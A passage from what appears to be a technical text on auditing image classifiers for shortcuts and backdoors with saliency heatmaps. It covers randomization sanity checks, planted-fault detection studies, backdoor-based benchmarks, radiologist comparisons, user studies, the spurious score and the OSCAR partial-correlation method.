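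### Disputes about the randomization tests

Later work questions how much a failure means. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used ordinary pictures, most of which have one main object. In such pictures, a map that merely traces edges will overlap with a correct map, whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) removed this overlap by putting two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and training one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the input gradient and guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. On this evidence, the test's outcome depends on the images, and the test gives no reason to prefer the input gradient to guided backpropagation. A knee X-ray with a tag resembles these two-object pictures,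 so an auditor should run the test on X-rays rather than rely on published ImageNet results.

The details of the randomization may matter too. Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two ways of drawing the random weights, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a result that depends on the technique. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it finds that methods which leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to the weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) criticizes tests that randomize from the output downwards.

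Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that randomizing the weights changes the function that the heatmap is supposed to explain. A difference between the heatmaps before and after randomization might then reflect the new function and reveal little about the quality of the method. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of accuracy. The test can still be used to check whether the heatmap depends on the weights at all, because that check requires changing the function.

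Researchers have since applied the tests beyond image classifiers of the 2010s. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to networks that locate objects in a picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to HiT, a vision transformer whose heatmaps score the picture patch by patch. A transformer cuts the picture into patches and processes them together, and most vision-language models use one. HiT's maps changed greatly after randomization, which the paper takes as a sign that they highlight the regions the model uses. The test can't support that conclusion, because Grad-CAM passed it in 2018 yet highlighted the dead zone of the masked VGG16, which could not affect the output. The test on HiT was also not independent, since the researchers who ran it had designed the maps.

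The weight test is quick and requires no new training, so it is reasonable to start with it. If a method fails on images like those in the audit, relying on it would require a good justification. Passing shows only that the method's heatmaps respond to the weights, so the auditor still doesn't know whether they would respond visibly to a hospital tag or a backdoor.

### Planting a fault and looking for it

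In a planted-fault test, the auditor trains models with a known fault, applies the attribution method, and counts how many of them the method reveals as faulty. Denain and Steinhardt ran this test on 24 faulty ResNet-50 networks, which they compared with 12 normal ones that differed from one another only in their random initialization.

The faulty networks came from seven families. Three were trained on images with added noise, six on images altered in small ways chosen to cause errors (adversarial training), and one on pictures redrawn in artistic styles, which made it rely more on shape than on texture. Most of these ten were visibly worse on the ordinary test set. The noise-trained networks, for example, reached at most 40% accuracy. The faults in the other fourteen networks were mostly harder to notice. Four were trained on images with the number of the correct class printed in the corner,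 six had backdoors, three were trained without any images of one particular class, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces.

To decide whether a heatmap was abnormal, Denain and Steinhardt measured its distance from the reference models' heatmaps for the same image. Let $z$ be the suspect model's heatmap, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the reference heatmaps and $d$ a measure of how different two pictures look. The anomaly score is

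$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

The score divides the suspect's average distance from the references by the references' average distance from one another. Suppose three references are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 apart, an average of 0.22. If the suspect's heatmap is 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36 away from theirs, an average of 0.33, the suspect's score is 0.33/0.22 = 1.5. A score near 1 would mean that the suspect differs from the normal models about as much as they differ from each other.

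They averaged the score over 50 random ImageNet images and counted a model as detected if its average was higher than that of all twelve references. This rule produces some false alarms, because a thirteenth normal model would have roughly a 1 in 13 (8%) chance of scoring highest. The table shows how many models each method detected.

| Fault | Models | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
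|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in training | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Redrawn pictures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Printed class number | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| One class missing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three methods did well on the first three families, but an accuracy test would usually have been enough to detect those faults. Guided backpropagation detected 67% of the backdoored models, Grad-CAM 50% and integrated gradients 17%. No method detected a model with a missing class or the one trained on blurred faces. Guided Grad-CAM detected the same number of models as Grad-CAM in every family. The best result for a subtle fault came from integrated gradients, which detected all four models with the printed class number fault. For three of these models, the number had appeared on at most half of the training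 images and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy.

Caricatures, which are not heatmaps, found the most backdoors. A caricature is an artificial picture that software generates to activate one layer of the network in the same way as the original image. Averaged over seven layers, caricatures detected all six backdoored models but only one of the four models whose planted fault involved a printed class number.

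These counts are too small to rank the methods. If we treat the six backdoors as a random sample from a larger population, four detections out of six are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 22% to 96%, at 95% confidence. The single detection by integrated gradients could easily be a false alarm. Zero detections out of three is compatible with a true rate of up to 71%.

The choice of distance also matters. Denain and Steinhardt used LPIPS, which compares two pictures through the internal features of another network and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. The figures above come from LPIPS with AlexNet. Guided backpropagation detected four of the six backdoored models with AlexNet, one with VGG and five with SqueezeNet. With either VGG or SqueezeNet, it detected one of the three missing-class models. The broad pattern is robust to the choice of distance, as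 Denain and Steinhardt say, but the results for guided backpropagation on backdoors are not. An auditor should therefore choose the distance before looking at the suspect model.

Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy. Real models differ in architecture and training settings as well as in the random starting point, so their normal heatmaps vary more and abnormal ones are harder to notice. Half of the backdoors came from altering 30% to 50% of the training images, far more than a careful attacker would need to alter. They therefore treat failing the tests as strong evidence against a method and passing them as weak evidence for it. The results are from 2022 and concern a single convolutional architecture, so an auditor with a vision transformer would have to rerun the test on transformers.

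### Why the same methods recognize triggered images

In a second experiment, the same attribution methods did very well on the same backdoored models. Denain and Steinhardt took 40 ordinary images and 40 images with the trigger added, computed an anomaly score for each image, and measured how well the score separated the two groups. The AUROC (another name for the AUC) was between 94% and 100% for all four methods on every backdoor.

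The results differed because the images did. The 50 images in the detection test were clean, and a backdoored model behaves almost like a normal one on clean images, so any sign of the backdoor had to come from side effects of the training. In the second experiment, half the images contained the trigger, which activated the backdoor. The toy backdoor function in the previous section behaved in the same way.

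Denain and Steinhardt call the second task localization, but it involves finding unusual images rather than pixels within them, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that the heatmap highlighted the trigger. Each heatmap explained the class the model had chosen, and a backdoored model almost always chooses the wrong class when the trigger is present. Its heatmap would therefore often explain a different class from the reference heatmaps, and that difference alone could make it look abnormal. In that case, an auditor could find the unusual images by comparing predicted classes, without using heatmaps.

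The result is also less useful where triggers are rare. Suppose the trigger appears in 10 of 100,000 images, and an auditor sets a threshold that catches 95% of triggered images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The auditor would have to look through about 5,000 clean images to find nine or ten triggered ones. An auditor who has no triggered images first has to produce some, for instance by trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that activates the backdoor.

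The methods did better on backdoors once they were given the relevant images, but this mostly did not happen for missing classes. The 50 images in the detection test were unlikely to include one from a missing class, since a random sample of that size would miss a given one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes about 95% of the time. When images from the missing class were supplied, Grad-CAM reached 81% for the missing breed of spaniel, but only 58% for the gown class and 59% for the backpack class, which with 80 images can't be distinguished from chance. For the printed class number, integrated gradients scored between 77% and 85% on three models, but 42% on the fourth, which was trained with the number on every image. Denain and Steinhardt expected the methods to do better as the cue became more common in training, and have no firm explanation for this result.

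An auditor should plant the fault in models of the same architecture as the one being audited, then test the heatmap method on the kind of images that will be available in the audit. Success on X-rays that contain the trigger is irrelevant if the auditor will have only clean ones. The auditor should also run the same test on several normal models, to count false alarms as well as detections. The hospital-tag experiments follow this pattern for shortcuts.

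### Using a trigger to check where the heat falls

Auditors can also use a planted backdoor to test whether a heatmap marks the right pixels. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a natural photograph, but if a small pattern switches a network's output, the heatmap should attribute most of that output to the pattern.

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called BackX on this idea. They retrain a normal model on a set of images that includes triggered ones, give it a triggered image and compute a heatmap for its prediction. Then they replace pixels of the triggered image with the corresponding pixels of the clean image, according to the heatmap's scores. If the heatmap is right, replacing the highest-scoring pixels removes the trigger. Because the replacement pixels come from the clean image, the test avoids the black squares that made occlusion hard to interpret.

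Yang and colleagues base the design of BackX on four requirements. A test should leave the model unchanged, keep the images similar to its training data, have a known correct answer, and use a measure that responds when the heatmap gets better or worse. Earlier benchmarks tend to meet only one of the first two. Blacking out the highest-scoring pixels produces images unlike the training data. Retraining the model on such images solves that problem, but the heatmaps being tested are then those of a different model. Yang and colleagues give BackX 3.5 on their own scale of 0 to 4, the highest score in their comparison, though independent ratings would be stronger evidence.

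Two earlier backdoor benchmarks had discouraging results. According to Denain and Steinhardt, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested seven attribution methods against more sophisticated attacks and found that most failed to locate the trigger. Casper and colleagues (2023) found that most methods roughly located the trigger but did no better than a simple baseline.

Even planting a trigger doesn't fully determine the correct heatmap. A network trained on a checkered square might respond to only two of its corners, and a score based on overlap with the whole square would then penalize a heatmap that correctly marked just those corners. A trigger that controls the output is also easy to detect. A hospital tag that slightly shifts the arthritis score, while the model also uses the joint itself, is harder to detect, and a method that succeeds on BackX might still miss it.

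### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

In medical imaging, researchers often judge a heatmap by comparing it with an expert's marking of the disease. CheXlocalize, a collection of Stanford chest X-rays, contains radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding. Its creators tested seven attribution methods against these outlines, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images for comparison. Grad-CAM did best overall, but its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often, in relative terms, than the point chosen by the second group, and 66% less often for lung lesions. Results were worst for small findings and those with complicated shapes, as one would expect from Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

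Poor overlap can mean that the model, the heatmap, or both are at fault. The model recognized support devices such as pacemakers and tubes very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the brightest point of the heatmap landed on the device in only 36% of cases. The model might have recognized these patients by some other cue, in which case the heatmap correctly showed a shortcut. Or it might have used the device, and the heatmap put the influence in the wrong place. The overlap score is low either way, so an auditor who relied on it could reject a sound model because of a bad heatmap.

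A heatmap can overlap well with the regions an expert would mark and still misrepresent what the model uses. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a chest X-ray classifier that scores an image patch by patch, describes a thought experiment with two attribution methods for a model that detects fractures. One highlights the bones, and the other highlights the laterality markers, the letters that show left and right on the film. A radiologist would prefer the first, but if the network relies on the markers, the second is the better explanation. The article also notes that human markings and heatmaps may differ for harmless reasons. For an enlarged heart, radiologists tend to outline the whole organ, whereas a heatmap typically highlights the edges most useful for telling a large heart from a normal one.

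An auditor can sometimes tell which explanation is right by editing the image. If removing the pacemaker lowers the score for support devices and a similar edit elsewhere doesn't, the model uses the pacemaker and the heatmap failed to show it. If the score doesn't change, the model either doesn't use the pacemaker or has another sufficient cue. The question is easier to answer with a planted fault, because the auditor already knows which cue the heatmap should highlight, so if it doesn't, the method has failed.

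### Automatic metrics and human users

Many researchers compare heatmaps by an automatic metric, which needs neither radiologists nor specially trained models. One common method reveals the image gradually, starting with the pixels the heatmap scores highest, and records how quickly the prediction recovers. The heatmap's grade is the area under the resulting curve. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, from 2024, reports grades for chest X-rays of 0.711 for integrated gradients and 0.594 for Grad-CAM. A random mask, which uses no information about the model, got 0.683.

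When a metric ranks Grad-CAM below random pixels, the ranking may reflect a weakness in Grad-CAM, or the metric may favour scattered pixels because they give the network a rough view of the whole chest. The study suggests that the metric is the more likely problem, because its ranking disagreed with a second metric and with a visual assessment of the maps. The study therefore advises caution in using the metric on these data. Visual assessment is weak evidence, though, because a map that traces edges can look convincing even if it has nothing to do with the model.

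Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared automatic metrics with the effects of heatmaps on people. They recruited 166 graduates in information or communication technology and showed each one heatmaps from one of three methods: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, which hides parts of a picture and measures how the output changes. The participants' tasks included estimating an image classifier's accuracy. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Grad-CAM improved people's performance most, but guided backpropagation scored best on the automatic metrics. Some metrics were associated with how well participants understood the classifier, often in a counterintuitive way.

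Guided backpropagation is also the method whose heatmaps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. An auditor who relied on metrics alone could therefore choose a method that fails the most basic check, at least on ordinary photographs. The lack of a difference in trust is equally a problem, because users may not notice when they have the less useful heatmap. But estimating a classifier's accuracy is different from auditing it. A closer test would give people a model with a planted fault, tell them nothing about the fault and count how many find it.

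## Testing for a suspected shortcut

An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it directly by adding the cue to the test images. The suspicion might come from the training data, a radiographer who knows how the hospital labels its films, or an odd-looking heatmap. Suppose the suspected cue is again the tag on the knee X-rays. The auditor wants evidence for claim 2, that the model relies on the tag across a stated population, or for claim 3, that it doesn't.

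### The procedure

The auditor starts by describing the cue precisely enough for someone else to reproduce it, for example as "white letters in the top left corner, 30 pixels wide" rather than "hospital markings." A result for one version of the cue may not hold when the letters are larger or in another corner.

The next step is to collect images that contain the cue and compute heatmaps for the class it is tied to. Adebayo and colleagues give both as conditions for confirming that a model relies on a visible cue. A heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't on the film, and if the tag counts towards arthritis, a heatmap for another class may not highlight it because it explains a different score. An auditor who doesn't know which class the tag favours can add it to a batch of films and see which class the model predicts more often.

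The auditor then computes the same heatmaps for a reference model that doesn't use the tag. If the tag is equally bright in both models' heatmaps, its brightness is weak evidence that the suspect model uses it.

So far the heatmaps have only made the suspicion more or less plausible. To confirm it, the auditor edits the images. Adding the tag to films without one shows whether the tag is enough to change the diagnosis, and removing it from films that have one shows whether the diagnosis depended on it. These two tests can give different results. In the earlier toy model, which needs only one of its two cues, adding a tag changes the answer for every healthy knee, but painting out the tag on an arthritic knee changes nothing. Each edit also needs a control, such as a blank rectangle of the same size.

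### The spurious score

The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues turns the adding test into a number. If $f(x)$ is the class that the model assigns to an image $x$ without the cue, $j$ the class the cue is tied to, and $x \oplus c$ the image with the cue $c$ added, the score is

$$\text{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big[\,f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\,\big]$$

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 untagged knee films. The model already calls 200 of them arthritic, so the auditor excludes these because the tag can't switch them to that diagnosis. When the auditor pastes the tag onto the other 800, the model calls 712 of them arthritic. The score is 712/800 = 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.87 to 0.91, so the model counts as tag-reliant under the 0.85 cut-off. If a blank white rectangle changes only 24 of the 800 diagnoses (3%), the tag's effect isn't simply the effect of adding a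 white patch.

The score counts only changes in the predicted class. A tag that raised the predicted probability of arthritis from 0.10 to 0.45 on every clearly healthy knee would score zero on those films, yet it would move many borderline knees into the wrong class. The auditor should also report the average change in probability.

The score doesn't cover removing the tag, but the auditor can calculate a similar rate for it. If the model calls 300 tagged films arthritic and painting out the tag changes 90 of those diagnoses, the removal rate is 0.30. The other 210 films may show real arthritis or contain another cue that is enough for the model to diagnose arthritis.

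### A white marker on pictures of cars

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) includes an experiment for practising most of this procedure. According to the preface, an AI model wrote the text, which is an extra reason to run the code and not just trust the numbers.

The experiment uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide. Birchfield trains a small convolutional network to tell cats from automobiles, with 300 training images per class. He then trains a second network on the same images after placing a five-pixel white square in the top left corner of every automobile image. The first network is the reference model.

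| | Accuracy, unmarked test images | Accuracy, marked test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Network trained with the marker | 63.0% | 98.0% |

Removing the marker lowers the second network's score by 35 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the network relies on the marker. An auditor who saw only its 98% score would have preferred it to the original.

The heatmaps are easy to score because the marker's position is known. On marked images, the brightest point of the second network's heatmap fell inside the marker 96% of the time with the input gradient and every time with Grad-CAM. For the original network, it never did with either method. The marker covers 2.4% of the picture, so a randomly placed point would rarely fall inside it.

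More surprisingly, the second network's brightest point still fell in the empty corner for 56% of unmarked images with the input gradient and 92% with Grad-CAM. This network probably responds to the corner in every picture, because an empty corner is evidence for "cat", whereas the toy backdoor left no trace on clean images. Birchfield attributes Grad-CAM's higher rate to averaging, which smooths out pixel-level noise. The comparison lacks a figure for the original network on unmarked images, which a repeat of the experiment should include.

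Anyone repeating the experiment can also calculate the spurious score by putting the marker on the cats and counting how many the network then labels as automobiles. The original experiment did not include this test. Its marked test set presumably has markers only on the automobiles, because a network that called every marked picture an automobile could not reach 98% if the cats had markers too. Birchfield suggests two other variations, shrinking the marker to two by two pixels and dimming it to a faint grey. In each case, the reader checks whether the network still relies on the marker and whether Grad-CAM still highlights it.

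### Three cues in three sets of images

A bright marker in a fixed corner is about the easiest shortcut to find. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) used harder images and a wider range of cues. They trained networks on hand X-rays sorted into five bone-age categories, knee X-rays in five grades of osteoarthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, they added one of three cues to the training images of a single class (pre-puberty, for the hands): a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They trained five models for each condition, using a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50, and used the spurious score to check that the models relied on the cue or ignored it as intended.

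They tested the input gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the image (50 in this study). They did not test Grad-CAM. They compared pairs of heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures look and is 1 for identical pictures. They treated values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

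Adebayo and colleagues used different measures for different audit situations. If the auditor knows the cue, the heatmap of a model that relies on it should match an expected map with all its heat on the cue. If the auditor doesn't know the cue and has only clean images, the reliant model's heatmaps need to look different from a normal model's, because otherwise the auditor can't use them to detect the reliance. To measure false alarms, Adebayo and colleagues gave normal models images with the cue and compared their heatmaps with the expected map and with those of a reliant model. High similarity in this test is also a problem, because it makes a normal model appear to rely on a cue that it doesn't use.

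The table gives the results for the tag, as the range over the four attribution methods.

| Heatmaps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant model and expected map, tagged images | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal model and expected map, tagged images | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Normal and tag-reliant models, tagged images | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
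| Normal and tag-reliant models, untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

For the hand X-rays, the tag-reliant models' heatmaps matched the expected map fairly well, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81, but models that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same map. For the dogs, the input gradient scored normal models higher (0.76) than tag-reliant ones (0.71), when it should have scored them lower. A tag highlighted in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. The tag's appearance may partly explain this, since integrated gradients tends to highlight bright pixels and guided backpropagation traces edges whatever the model has learned.

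The procedure includes a reference model because a heatmap method can also give normal models high scores. With integrated gradients on the hand images, the similarity was 0.67 for tag-reliant models and 0.46 for normal ones, the widest gap of the four methods. Guided backpropagation had the highest score for tag-reliant models, 0.81, but also the highest for normal ones, 0.61. An auditor who chose the method that showed known tags most brightly would choose guided backpropagation and get more false alarms.

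The stripes gave much the same results as the tag, but the blur did not. For models that relied on a blurred background, similarity to the expected map was only 0.13 to 0.21 for the hands, 0.13 to 0.31 for the knees and 0.29 to 0.35 for the dogs. All four methods failed although the researchers knew what they were looking for. Even a perfect heatmap would have been of limited use, because it would have highlighted the background without showing that the blur mattered. The adding test avoids this problem, because an auditor who suspects blur can blur the background of a few hundred films and count the changed diagnoses, which is how Adebayo and colleagues knew that their models relied on it.

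The results for untagged images are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no conclusive sign of a cue the auditor doesn't know. The guided backpropagation results on the hands support this, since the heatmaps of reliant and normal models looked much alike, with a similarity of 0.75. For the other three methods the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. The measure can't show whether the shortcut caused the difference, because two normal models with different random starting weights may differ as much. Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score avoids this problem.

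### What people conclude from the heatmaps

An audit usually ends with a person looking at the evidence. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied that step using a model with a background shortcut. They cut birds and dogs out of photos and placed all the birds against the sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images labelled pictures of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy even when they contained no animal, so the background alone was enough to predict the label.

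They tested 15 attribution methods on this network, comparing each heatmap with a map that had all the heat on the background. Thirteen methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 in a second comparison, which was more lenient because it weighted the expected map by the method's own heatmap for the empty background. Most of the methods marked the background to some extent. This contrasts with the blur result two years later, perhaps because sky and bamboo differ in colour and texture, while the blur only softened the existing background.

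The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. For a normal model, the median rating was 4 with the input gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the model with the background shortcut, the median was 2 with the input gradient and SmoothGrad, but with integrated gradients it was 3, the same as for the normal model.

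Most participants who saw the shortcut model said that the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, and gave its wrong predictions as their main reason. Judging a model by its wrong predictions is a problem in an audit for shortcuts, because a model that uses a shortcut predicts correctly whenever the cue and the label agree.

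Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people for the 2022 study. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and gave the other, blinded group no warning. Participants rated a dog-breed classifier on the same five-point scale, using SmoothGrad heatmaps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. One of the alternatives, TCAV, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as pictures with tags. The other ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

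| Median rating | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, warned | Cue-reliant model, blinded | Cue-reliant model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Blinded participants who saw heatmaps gave the cue-reliant model a median rating of 3, one point lower than those who saw only predictions. The heatmaps seem to have made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so they did not reject the model. The warning did not lower the rating further. People rejected the model only when they had both TCAV and the warning, and TCAV requires someone to name the cue and collect examples of it first.

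The participants had to rate the model on what they saw and could not run their own tests. An auditor who was unsure about a heatmap could resolve the doubt by pasting the tag onto more images. The study is therefore good evidence against approving a model because its heatmaps look acceptable, but weaker evidence against using heatmaps to choose what to test.

### Differences that people can't see

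People may have failed to reject the faulty models because the heatmaps contained no sign of the fault, or because they contained one that people could not see. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a reply to the 2022 study, distinguished between these possibilities by giving the heatmaps to another classifier.

Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 models that relied on a planted cue and 100 that didn't. They then trained a second classifier to tell the two groups apart using the heatmaps of 70 models from each group, and tested it on the heatmaps of the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, which suggests that the heatmaps contain no usable information about the cue. The researchers had wanted a more theoretical measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which expresses in bits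 how far apart two distributions are. However, the classifier's loss approximates this divergence only if the classifier is nearly perfect, which it seldom was, so they used accuracy instead.

The experiments used integrated gradients on two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, 3dshapes and dSprites, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the cue. Across the three cues, the score was 0.987 to 1.00 on 3dshapes and 0.72 to 0.83 on dSprites. Images that lack the cue and belong to a class unrelated to it are the most informative, because a person would see no obvious sign of a shortcut in their heatmaps. For these images, the score was still at least 0.98 on 3dshapes, but only 0.59 to 0.69 on dSprites.

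So heatmaps of clean images can contain a lot of information about a shortcut. This weakens any general claim that heatmaps show nothing about unknown cues, but it does not give the auditor a way to find such a cue. The classifier had learned from 70 models with the same planted cue. An auditor who could build such models would already know the cue, and could test for it with far less effort by pasting it into some images. The classifier would be more useful if it could learn from models that rely on tags and then recognize one that relies on blur. The result also depends on the images, as the drop from 3dshapes to dSprites shows, and real X-rays vary much more than computer-generated shapes.

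Cardozo and colleagues also criticize the use of SSIM. In an artificial example, they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, and the known-cue measure was still 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. The divergence score for the same noise was 0.51, which is close to chance, as it should be. In the 2022 study, by contrast, two random images had an SSIM of almost zero. The scaling of the heatmaps may explain the discrepancy, because SSIM includes constants that push the score towards 1 when both images have little contrast. Since SSIM scores can differ this much between experiments, an auditor shouldn't reuse a cut-off such as 0.75 from another experiment. It is safer to compare the suspect model with a reference model under identical settings.

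### Cues that an auditor can't paste in

Some suspected cues are hard to add or remove. A chest X-ray may reveal the patient's sex through the shadow of breast tissue and through differences that radiologists don't notice, and no simple edit would change them all. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for such cases, called OSCAR, which tests whether the suspect model uses the same parts of the image as a model trained to predict the patient's sex.

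OSCAR needs three models. The first is the suspect model, for example one that detects fluid around the lungs. The second is a baseline trained for the same task on data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes. The third is trained to predict sex from the same balanced images.

The auditor computes heatmaps from all three models for every test image, divides each heatmap into regions, and averages the heat within each region. The regions can be squares in a grid, patches that follow the edges in the image, or the parts of an anatomical atlas. The auditor ranks the regions in each heatmap from most to least important, then, for each model, takes each region's median rank over all the test images. Ranking removes differences in overall brightness between the models' heatmaps.

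Comparing the suspect model's list directly with the sex model's list could mislead, because both models may concentrate on the chest and ignore the black border. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which measures the agreement between two lists after removing what a third list explains. If $r_{TS}$ is the correlation between the suspect model (T, the model under test) and the sex model (S), and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{SB}$ are their correlations with the baseline (B), then

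$$\rho_{TS\cdot B} = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

Suppose the suspect model's list correlates at 0.80 with the sex model's list and 0.50 with the baseline's, and the latter two correlate at 0.40. The partial correlation between the suspect and sex models' lists, controlling for the baseline's, is 0.60/0.79 = 0.76, so most of the agreement remains. If the three correlations were instead 0.40, 0.90 and 0.45, in the same order, the partial correlation would be about −0.01. The two lists would then agree only about as much as their shared resemblance to the baseline's predicts.

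To estimate whether the correlation could be due to chance, a permutation test shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the recalculated correlation is at least as extreme as the real one. The software also resamples the test images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval. The permutation test probably overstates the evidence, because neighbouring regions are not independent. With 16-pixel squares, an image 224 pixels wide has 196 regions, but the last feature maps of a ResNet-50 have only 49 cells, so Grad-CAM stretches each cell over several regions. Shuffling breaks up this smoothness, and two unrelated smooth maps correlate strongly by chance more often than two shuffled ones.

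Achara and colleagues planted strong shortcuts to test the method. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair, and the training data contained 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who were not blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. They skewed a set of chest X-rays in the same way, so that nearly all patients with fluid around the lungs were women, and used brain scans in which nearly all patients with Alzheimer's disease were men. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, the partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for the faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for the chest X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans.

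The correlations fell as Achara and colleagues made the training data more balanced, as a measure of shortcut reliance should. When the under-represented groups made up 40% of the training data, the correlation was near zero for the chest X-rays and negative for the faces. They think this is because cues to sex are concentrated in parts of the face but spread across the chest. Because the score can be negative, an auditor can't assume a harmless model will score zero, and would have to measure what normal models score on the same data.

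A model's internal features can contain information about sex whether or not the model relies on it, so the simpler test of checking for that information would not reveal the shortcut. On the faces, a linear classifier could predict sex from these features with an AUC of 0.982 for the most skewed ResNet-50 and 0.972 for the baseline.

Accuracy by group is a stronger alternative to OSCAR. OSCAR requires test images labelled by sex, and anyone who has those can compare accuracy across the four combinations of sex and diagnosis without a heatmap. In the face experiment, the most skewed ResNet-50 was only 21% accurate on its worst group, which is alarming by itself. OSCAR adds a map of the regions that contribute most to the correlation. For the faces, these included the lower part of the face, where one would expect signs of sex but not of hair colour.

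Achara and colleagues tested the maps by reweighting features inside the network, reducing the weight of those from regions that agreed with the sex model and increasing the weight of those from regions that agreed with the baseline. Worst-group accuracy on the faces rose from 21% to 75% with the ResNet-50 and from 17% to 38% with another network, Inception v3. Randomly shifted maps left the ResNet-50's average at 21%, so the location of the regions mattered. On the chest X-rays, accuracy changed little, from 26% to 30% with the ResNet-50 and from 35% to 33% with Inception v3, so the intervention gives much less support to the high correlations there.

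To use OSCAR, an auditor needs a label for the suspected attribute on every image and enough data to train a balanced baseline. Achara and colleagues could not fully balance the brain scans because too few patients belonged to the rarer groups. If the baseline has learned part of the same shortcut, OSCAR would miss that part, because the partial correlation removes whatever the baseline explains. OSCAR can also miss a shortcut that affects only a small subgroup, because it takes a median over the whole test set.

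The images must also line up, so that a given region shows the same part of the body in each one. Cropped faces and frontal chest X-rays roughly line up already, and software can align brain scans to an atlas. A hospital tag may appear in different places, if technicians put it in whichever corner is free. Its heat would then be spread over several regions and might not stand out in any of them, so the auditor would do better to test such a tag by adding it to images that lack it and removing it from images that have it.

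## Searching for shortcuts nobody has suspected

An auditor has to identify a cue before testing it by adding it to images or removing it. The search first has to find a candidate, either in the model's behaviour or in the data. Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow and, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, can't establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Some methods therefore compare heatmaps across a whole set of images and look for groups that the model treats alike.

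### Sorting heatmaps into groups

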